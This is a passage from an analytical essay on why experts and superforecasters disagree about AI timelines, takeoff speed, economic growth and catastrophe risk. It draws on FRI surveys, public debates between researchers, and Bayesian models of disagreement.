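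Differences in recruitment may explain much of the contrast. About 42% of the 2022 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. In LEAP's first wave, 28% of the experts had some tie to effective altruism, and FRI weighted the answers so that this group counted for about 12%. Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting barely changed the results, and that economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts. This suggests that neither the share of experts with ties to effective altruism nor the mix of fields determines the results on its own, but it doesn't show what the 2022 experts would have answered in 2026.

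The superforecasters are easier to compare, because FRI drew them from much the same pool both times. Their median date was 2060 for the tournament's "advanced AI" and 2047 for LEAP's AGI, which appears to be at least as hard to achieve. But the 2047 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and would be some years later without that assumption. Superforecasters seem to have brought their dates forward since 2022, but the two questions are too different to say by how much.

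### The mistake about rapid progress

In the first wave of its survey, FRI described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI would be a useful assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it would write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days and weeks, outperform any human software engineer and develop cures for cancer on its own. FRI's white paper at first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

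FRI had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A footnote described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text treated them as the probability of the scenario itself. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked out how much it could matter.

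Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect to choose "rapid" is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is her best answer if FRI scores her by the square of her error, as titotal says. If it scored her by the plain size of her error, she should say 20%, the share in the more likely case. Conversely, a forecaster with the same opinion of the panel who worked out the sum and answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

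Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question, including its scenarios, was three and a half pages long and did not restate the task at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, later said he had misread it. The 23% probably combines answers from people who understood the question differently, so it is poor evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

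FRI corrected the white paper, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question but cannot show what each respondent meant. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had repeated the original reading, presenting the figure as the odds experts gave to technology leaders' timelines.

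FRI asked about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can count how many panelists say it was and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the white paper's authors, also argued that asking a stubborn person about his peers separates his own view from the group's. He said the mistake did not greatly affect the paper's main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this last point but wanted FRI to also ask directly for the probability of rapid progress. A single question about the panel cannot show whether a forecaster doubts rapid progress or doubts the panel's judgment.

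Bouchard also objected that the scenarios themselves may have pushed the answers up. Even the slow scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is not exact, because the robots in the scenario were slow and needed occasional help. But a respondent who took "slow" to mean the least progress that could reasonably happen would have had no option for anything slower.

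The later medians come from FRI's summary posts, which can leave out detail even when their figures are right. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post on Wave 5 omitted nuance in the full report. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters from which FRI recruited, so it has an interest in how people describe those superforecasters' views.

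### Risk and growth if AI advances quickly

In two waves in mid-2026, FRI asked panelists to forecast what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid. These answers don't depend on how likely anyone thinks rapid progress is.

Wave 9 was about harm. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

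| AI causes a catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% without assuming anything about the speed of AI progress. LEAP's experts gave a similar figure only when they assumed rapid progress. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, to a much smaller disaster in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters are evidently not less worried than experts about every kind of harm, and in earlier studies they were most skeptical of the most extreme outcomes.

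In Wave 10, panelists forecast economic growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rapid AI progress to bring growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance that it would be 10% or more. For developing economies, the forecast was close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and cut off the usual route out of poverty.

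These forecasts are far below the 15% threshold for transformative growth, even though panelists assumed for these forecasts that AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030. But the growth forecasts FRI highlighted are all for 2050, and an expert who expected a boom in the 2030s could have given the same answer. With that caveat, the median expert on this panel could come to believe that AI will advance rapidly and still expect an economy much closer to the one the 2023 skeptics described.

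## Public debates between researchers on takeoff and growth

Some researchers have debated AI acceleration publicly under their own names, and a few gave probabilities. Three of these exchanges are directly about takeoff or economic growth, which FRI's debates mostly treated as side questions. Each involves two to five people with known positions who chose to take part, so the exchanges can't show how often argument changes minds. They are useful because each side could explain in detail what it disagreed with.

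### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated takeoff in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to transform the economy visibly before it became powerful enough to do that.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which is above the 15% threshold for transformative growth.

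Christiano reasoned that any very powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors. If one system could remake the world in a day, somebody would have built another years earlier that could do it in a month. He expected that at some point AI would double the speed of AI research as a whole, even with the delays people still caused. It might double the speed again six months later, and again three months after that.

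Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing at 1.001, though the reactor has barely changed. Similarly, human brains are much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from adding much to growth. He said that designing a vaccine already took only a day, while getting permission to sell it took years. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, robots and solar panels, and that some countries would surely let people build them.

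Christiano wanted to bet because he thought Yudkowsky was claiming credit for past surprises without having predicted them. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like Christiano's view coming true. But if the growth never came, Yudkowsky could not collect on the bet until the world ended. They also discussed revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, while Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a huge leap.

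Christiano and Yudkowsky ended the chat without a bet. Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even though he thought someone might come out of nowhere with one that ended the world. This changed Christiano's understanding of Yudkowsky's view, but neither man reported changing his own forecast of takeoff. Yudkowsky later commented that both of them would predict the near future by extending straight lines. Christiano answered that if so, Yudkowsky should not point to the next five years as evidence for his view.

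### The Olympiad forecast

That November, Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about when AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that it would happen by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave about 1% for 2024, then less than 4% for the end of 2025. He then looked through ten past contests and found that four solved problems were enough for gold more often than he remembered, and that a machine might solve some of the problems mechanically. He raised his forecast of gold to 8% and kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem.

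Christiano doubled his forecast after checking old exam papers, though he thought other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him too. Doubling a forecast is a large change by the standards of this literature. Yudkowsky said that hearing Christiano's 1% had probably shifted his overall estimate somewhat, but he kept his forecast at 16% because he thought they should compare estimates they had reached independently. Public forecasts can therefore leave out some of what debaters learn from each other.

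In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the final terms of the bet in early 2022 and said roughly how a gold medal would change his views on AI timelines and takeoff. The last column below follows from his other figures, because his forecasts after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely he thought that outcome was, must average to his forecasts at the time.

| Christiano's forecast | In early 2022 | If AI wins gold | If it does not |
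|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| Hard (very fast) takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their credibility. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability that an AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 8%. A reader who had trusted them equally should therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. Otherwise, the reader should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% divided by 84%).

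AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged success. The terms were somewhat unclear because the two men had talked at different points about the end of 2025 and about an AI built before that year's contest. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to "yes" after he confirmed the result. The market covered only the gold medal, not the forecast about the hardest problem.

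Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence about which of them is right about takeoff. Both had thought gold unlikely. A reader who considered Christiano nine times as likely to be right beforehand should still consider him four and a half times as likely. A reader would need seven independent results of this kind to go from 10 to 1 in Christiano's favor to at least 10 to 1 in Yudkowsky's. Even an update of this size may be too large. One commenter thought a win should raise the weight given to the winner's views by about 5%, and Christiano accepted that readers could reasonably not update much, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

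Christiano also explained in advance why the result would not bear much on his main argument. He expected smooth progress in areas where many people were already investing heavily, and few had invested in automated theorem proving, so a sudden jump there was compatible with smooth progress elsewhere. But he had also said that gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff by 20 points. The 40% and 50% in the table are his predictions of what he would think, and participants in the 2023 project did not always react to events as they had expected.

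A bet on growth would have tested the dispute more directly. Yudkowsky said they settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling within four years. In reply, Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Growth at that threshold would raise output by about 46% over the four years, well short of doubling it. The earlier difficulty also remained, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end.

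### Besiroglu and Clancy on explosive growth

*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 written debate between Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and Epoch, and Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, about what would happen to the economy if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined "explosive" growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Income per person grew by about 2% a year over that century, so this means roughly 20% a year for ten years, which is much stricter than FRI's test for transformative growth.

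Assuming AI had already reached human ability across the board, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Clancy mostly expected any explosive growth to be near the low end of "explosive." Besiroglu considered it about 80% likely that AI would reach human ability across the board this century.

Besiroglu's case starts from a standard theory of growth. Doubling all the workers and machines in an economy should double its output, since people could build a copy of every factory. But more workers also have more ideas, and everybody can use the same idea at once, so output more than doubles. A richer economy can then support more workers, who have more ideas. Human reproduction has limited this loop, because populations grow by a few percent a year at most. AI workers would run on chips, which investors can multiply much faster.

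Clancy answered with a model in which inventing new technology requires many different tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, invention goes only twice as fast, however quick the machines are. If machines instead take over 1% of the tasks each year, 1% of the workers are freed for the rest. If discoveries also get harder, so that every task needs 1% more labor each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this matched the 20th century, when automation transformed work without speeding up growth.

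In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely require one or the other, and he expected both. He said the computing power used to train AI had grown about 100-million-fold in a decade. (The six-month doubling time he also gave implies about a millionfold.) At that pace, he argued, computing power would go from enough to automate the first 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades. He thought output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if a quarter of tasks could not be automated.

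Clancy pointed out that all this extra computing had not yet accelerated the economy. He expected very many small obstacles. Crops take time to grow, new drugs need trials, much of what workers know is not written down, and people may insist on human judges and politicians. Besiroglu replied to several of these points individually, arguing, for example, that firms could launch many rocket designs at once instead of waiting a year between attempts. Clancy found the replies speculative and said the obstacles mattered because there were so many of them, even if none was decisive.

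Besiroglu concluded that a reasonable probability of explosive growth, given human-level AI, was between 25% and 75%. The range is centred below his opening figure of 65% but includes it, and he did not say that he had changed his estimate. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% is below the range, and he ended without giving a new number. He suggested that they meet again once income per person had tripled, which would take about six years at 20% growth and 55 years at 2%.

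### The joint statement on AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two teams published widely read and seemingly opposed forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI systems that automate AI research within about two years and soon far surpass humans. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread over decades, as electricity did. Lifland and Kapoor debated the two views on stage in May. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's prediction was plausible but thought continued rapid progress much more likely.

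That July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop and tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Many of these points depend on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best people, and faster and more cheaply.

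Both teams thought that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade, though it probably would not arrive before 2029. They thought AI might beat the best human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but neither team would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed on policies, including independent audits of AI developers and a ban on giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They wanted governments to watch for any company whose AI was improving rapidly in secret.

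The AI 2027 authors had moved their median dates for strong AGI since the spring.

| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attributed these changes to events since April and improvements in their forecasting model, and did not mention the discussions. The changes brought them closer to Kapoor and Narayanan, who gave no date for strong AGI and reported no change of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

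*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project team behind AI 2027, called the team's biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan "paradigmatic". The team expected AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thought this would remove the practical limits the other side relied on. Kapoor and Narayanan thought such a loop would still run into outside bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, but accepted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself.

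Both teams expect high test scores, so those scores will not settle the disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan think the tests are a poor measure of whether AI can do a job. AI 2027 acknowledges the gap between test scores and job performance but treats some tests, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. A record score on RE-Bench could therefore make the AI 2027 team more confident without changing Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

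### Why ordinary growth would not settle the dispute

Predictions about economic growth do not divide these writers neatly by how alarmed they are. Kapoor and Narayanan, the least alarmed, predict gradual growth because firms and institutions adopt new technology slowly. Yudkowsky, the most alarmed, predicted ordinary growth until disaster struck, for a similar reason. Another ten years of 3% growth would be consistent with both predictions. It would count somewhat against Christiano's, but he gave only a 25% chance to four very fast years before 2045. It would not count against Besiroglu's 65% estimate unless AI could by then do nearly everything that people do.

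The speed of AI research may be a better test. Christiano expected AI to make the field about twice as productive while people were still contributing. Both teams behind the 2025 statement thought that automating part of the research would leave the rest as a bottleneck, so progress would not accelerate dramatically before strong AGI. A doubling in speed while people still do essential work would fit Christiano's view better than theirs.

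In a 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress by tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. METR later used this idea in its definition of a threefold acceleration. Yudkowsky thought it would be a "cool thing to measure", but it wasn't obvious to him that it was relevant to anything important.

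## Why exchanging arguments moved people so little

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept their forecasts of takeoff after long public arguments, and the 22 participants in FRI's 2023 project barely changed their forecasts of existential catastrophe over eight weeks. In theory, reasonable people could also have barely changed their forecasts, so these results don't by themselves show that anyone was being stubborn.

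### When reasonable people must agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason perfectly cannot disagree if they start from the same prior (the probability they gave before seeing any evidence) and their present opinions are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Suppose two people each give catastrophe a 1% chance. They then study independent evidence, and one arrives at 25% and the other at 0.1%. The first person's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 33, and the second person's must have divided them by about 10. If they know and trust all this about each other, hearing the other's number is as good as seeing the other's evidence. Each should apply both factors to the original odds, so they will agree on 3.2% without exchanging any arguments.

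Nobody in FRI's studies behaved like this, but the conditions for it did not hold. FRI picked the 2023 groups because they disagreed, and there is no reason to think they ever shared a starting point. In the 2022 tournament, opinions were not fully common knowledge. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk.

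Without a shared prior, good reasoning can push people further apart. Suppose the worried forecaster starts at 25% and the skeptic at 0.1%, and both then learn something they consider three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each multiplies their odds by three. The worried forecaster goes from 1:3 to even odds, or 50%, and the skeptic goes from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. Both have updated correctly, and the gap between their probabilities has doubled. The table continues the example with more independent evidence of the same strength.

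| Pieces of evidence | Worried forecaster | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3% | 49.7 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.6% | 87.4 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 42% | 57 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.3% | 1.7 |

The gap in log-odds is 5.8 in every row. The gap in percentage points grows at first, then nearly vanishes once the evidence outweighs both starting points. That takes about ten strong, independent findings that all point the same way, far more than anyone could expect from two months of discussion.

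This explains why two groups might fail to converge, but it doesn't quite fit what happened in 2023, when the two medians moved slightly toward each other. If both groups had been responding in the same way to the same evidence, their odds would have moved in the same direction. Each side may have learned something from the other or given the other's opinion a little weight, unless the policy news and rounding discussed earlier account for the changes.

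### When people read the same evidence differently

Many economic models assume that people share a prior. According to *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, the usual defense is that enough common experience will eliminate people's initial differences. Earlier theorems supported this defense by showing that people's beliefs eventually merge if they know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis and see infinitely many observations.

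*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016) shows that people can see the same endless stream of evidence and still disagree substantially if they are even slightly unsure how that evidence relates to the truth.

Imagine that developers test AI systems for deception year after year, and that 5% of the tests find some. If everyone knew that dangerous systems fail 5% of such tests and safe ones 1%, the results would settle the matter. But suppose nobody is sure what failure rate to expect from either kind. The worried forecaster thinks a 5% rate is twice as likely if AI is headed for catastrophe. The skeptic thinks it is half as likely, because it shows that testers are catching the problem. Each person's final odds are then

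odds after testing = odds before × P(5% rate, given catastrophe) / P(5% rate, given no catastrophe).

The worried forecaster rises from 25% to 40%, and the skeptic falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. Further tests only confirm the 5% that both already accept, so their forecasts stay at 40% and 0.05% permanently. The doubt in this example is large, but the economists proved that in some cases a vanishingly small doubt is enough to cause lasting disagreement.

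AI forecasters read evidence differently. Participants in the 2023 project split almost evenly on whether transformative growth would be a good or a bad sign, and some in the concerned group would have been reassured if evaluators had detected dangerous abilities in a model. FRI discarded only 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, for being logically incoherent, so confusion alone doesn't explain these differences.

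The theory shows that careful people can keep disagreeing, but it doesn't show that these forecasters were careful. It can also fit almost any pair of forecasts, given some choice of priors. And it treats arguments as evidence, although many arguments only draw out what follows from facts both sides already know. A perfect reasoner would have worked out those implications beforehand, so hearing them would not change its forecast. Real people can learn from such arguments, so their failure to change their forecasts needs a psychological explanation as well as a mathematical one.

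### Motives and the distance of the answer

In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have moved so little because they had limited powers of reasoning and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, doing so more freely when they were at less risk of being embarrassed by the answer. They would find the lack of movement more puzzling if participants had been Bayesian agents, who methodically weigh clues about the distant future and update by the rules of probability. As evidence for their explanation, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated what others would forecast.

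Both findings fit the explanation, but both could also arise without a motive. A person who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans will give high forecasts only for dates after that. Someone who mostly meets worried people will overestimate how worried everyone else is. Both findings also concern the people most alarmed about AI, so they do little to explain why superforecasters didn't change their views. The lack of movement is puzzling for Bayesian agents only if they began with similar priors or heard strong evidence that was new to them.

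Motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, could affect both sides. An alignment researcher has built a career on the danger being real, and a superforecaster has a reputation for not falling for hype. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility and cite psychological research on it, but did not measure it. Some of the participants' behavior counts against a strong version of this explanation. All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them, which made their own field look slightly less urgent, and several skeptics volunteered that their estimates were alarmingly high.

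Forecasters may also have a good reason to change their minds little about the distant future. In a 2022 technical report, Karger and colleagues wrote that good proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive. Events before 2030 may reveal little about 2100, and if so, forecasters should not react much to arguments about those events. This explanation differs from the claim that people indulge their biases when nobody can check their answers, but both predict small changes on distant questions.

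An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people the same evidence about a distant question but holding only some of them accountable for how they respond. If only the lack of information matters, accountability should make no difference. FRI's repeated survey of its panel comes closest to showing the effect of feedback. Superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact after a year in which models had beaten expectations and FRI had published the superforecasters' past errors. But a lot of new information about AI also came out that year, so the change fits both explanations.

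### Different starting points about the world

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed throughout the 2023 project that many of the disagreements were not really about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For skeptics, it was the claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, while for the concerned group it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

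The groups relied on different historical precedents. Skeptics pointed to the slow spread of most technologies and to scares that came to nothing, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Wesley, one of the concerned participants, thought comparisons with past events deserved less weight here than in ordinary forecasting. Blake replied that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory rests on something as solid as mathematics.

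The two groups also calculated their estimates differently. Teshi, who was in the concerned group, described the skeptics' method as "default-success", which means listing everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying the probabilities. The concerned group's method was "default-failure", which means listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose one forecaster thinks five things must go wrong and gives each a 30% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened. Her probability of extinction is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Another thinks five things must go right and gives each a 90% chance on the same terms. His probability of survival is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves extinction at 41%. His estimate of extinction is about 170 times hers, even though he gives each of his steps only a 10% chance of going wrong and she gives each of hers 30%.

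If she persuades him that one of his steps is certain to go right, his estimate of extinction drops only to 34%. If he persuades her that one of hers is twice as likely to go wrong, her estimate rises to 0.49%. They can keep changing each other's minds about single steps for weeks and still be far apart, because neither has questioned whether to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive or the things that must go wrong for it to die out. Three skeptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

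Rosenberg and colleagues develop this explanation more fully than any other, but it rests on their reading of what participants wrote, and they say that a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. It also may only restate the problem. Saying that people disagree about AI because they trust different kinds of argument explains the disagreement only if they also do so on other topics.

The 2022 tournament offers a little evidence that experts and superforecasters differ in general outlook. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and disease. But the gap was much larger for AI, so a general difference can explain at most part of it. The experts on other risks were also mostly different people from the AI experts, and their higher estimates may reflect their own reasons for entering their fields.

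A study of public talk about AI casts doubt on a simple version of the worldview explanation. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the conclusions were incompatible. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts.

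Koçak and colleagues found that within a topic, pessimists and optimists used a similar mix of premises, which counts against the idea that pessimists reason from theory and optimists from experience. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises, 5.85 on average against 5.47 for optimistic ones. Both sides also appealed to history. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superhuman AI cannot be controlled, relied on the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.

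The study looked at podcast guests rather than forecasters, and about three quarters of the conclusions rested partly on unstated premises that the language models had to infer. The categories are also broad, so they may miss differences in how much weight each side gives the same kind of premise. Still, the study weakens another possible explanation, that the two sides want different things. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. Values mattered much more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether comfort from a machine counts as human connection.

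Evidence can in principle settle a dispute about causes better than one about values, but the disputed causes here involve AI systems that do not exist yet.

### Trust in the other side

In 2023, each group said it would learn more if people like its own members changed their minds than if people like the other group's members did. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups did not trust each other's reasoning enough to change their views much in response to each other's opinions.

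A rough calculation, which assumes that all the movement in 2023 came from deference, suggests that the two groups put little trust in each other's judgment. Measured in log-odds, the skeptics' median moved about 3% of the way toward the concerned group's starting point, and the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way toward the skeptics'. If each group had given the other's opinion as much weight as its own, both medians would have ended at about 1.8%.

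The forecasters' resistance to each other's arguments can look tribal. Gus told the others that he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very wary of them, and Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The tournament may have strengthened group loyalties by having the members of each side talk to one another before the two sides met.

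But low trust can be reasonable, because neither group has a record of accurate forecasts about catastrophe. Besides, an opinion is informative only if it is surprising. A skeptic who joins a project knowing that the other side is worried about AI learns almost nothing when they say so. She might still learn from their reasons, but only if she hasn't heard them before.

### Arguments that people had already heard

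The skeptics in 2023 had spent months in the tournament with worried experts, and by the end of the project most could restate the other side's case. If a forecaster has already weighed an argument, hearing it again should not change her forecast. She also should not expect a discussion to raise her forecast on average, just as her conditional forecasts must average out to her present one.

If little of what they heard was new, both sides could have responded properly by barely changing their forecasts, even though they cannot both have the right probability. In that case the mistake, whoever made it, probably happened before the project began, when they first formed their views.

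The defense is weaker for 2022, when many of the superforecasters McCluskey met had not taken AI seriously. The case for concern should have been new to them, yet they hardly changed their views. They may never have heard a strong version of it, so it remains unclear how superforecasters with no previous exposure would respond to the best arguments.

Some AI specialists do not know the arguments either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. One cluster of respondents saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. The respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with the ideas behind that concern.

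The survey's link between knowledge and worry doesn't show that reading about AI's dangers makes people worried, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about them. Only about one in ten of those invited answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, which strengthens the link. The survey still suggests that unfamiliarity may matter among AI researchers in general, though unfamiliarity cannot explain much about the 2023 skeptics.

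### A trial result that forecasters had not expected

Beliefs have moved more in other settings, such as FRI's 2026 biosecurity study, in which forecasters learned the result of a laboratory trial. That study concerned the risk of a disease outbreak, not AI extinction or acceleration.

In the underlying trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, while others could use only the internet. Forecasters had expected the models to help a great deal.

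| Completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

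That is a change of about 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 0.2 for the skeptics' median and 0.3 for the concerned group's in 2023. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but a surprising result on a question due to resolve within three years seems to have changed people's forecasts only somewhat more than eight weeks of discussion about 2100. Nearly half of them did not change their forecasts at all. This counts against the idea that the only reason forecasts of catastrophe stay the same is that the answers are decades away.

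One reason the change was small is that an outbreak depends on more than beginners' skill, so an experiment that settles that one step can leave the others as uncertain as before. When FRI asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found language models made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median risk estimate only about doubled.

The trial may not fully explain why the forecasts also narrowed, since participants had seen each other's forecasts too. Its reassuring result could explain why people with high forecasts lowered them, but it would not easily explain why nine people raised theirs. Those nine may have been reacting to their peers' forecasts. FRI could have separated the two influences by showing some forecasters only the trial results and others only the forecasts.

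### A public talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report 89 audience members' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Across seven probability ranges, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

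| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. The pattern among the rest is what we would expect if people mainly change their forecasts in response to arguments they have not heard before. The groups started with similar forecasts, so the newcomers' forecasts did not rise more just because they started lower. The experts' decline means little because it comes from only two people.

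The event looks more persuasive than FRI's projects partly because its audience started with probabilities further from zero than the skeptics' were. The audience's average rose by about 0.26 in log-odds, which would take a skeptic from 0.1% to 0.13%, close to the change in the skeptics' median in 2023. Even the newcomers' 12-point rise, if they began near 50%, would be equivalent to a rise from 0.1% to 0.16%.

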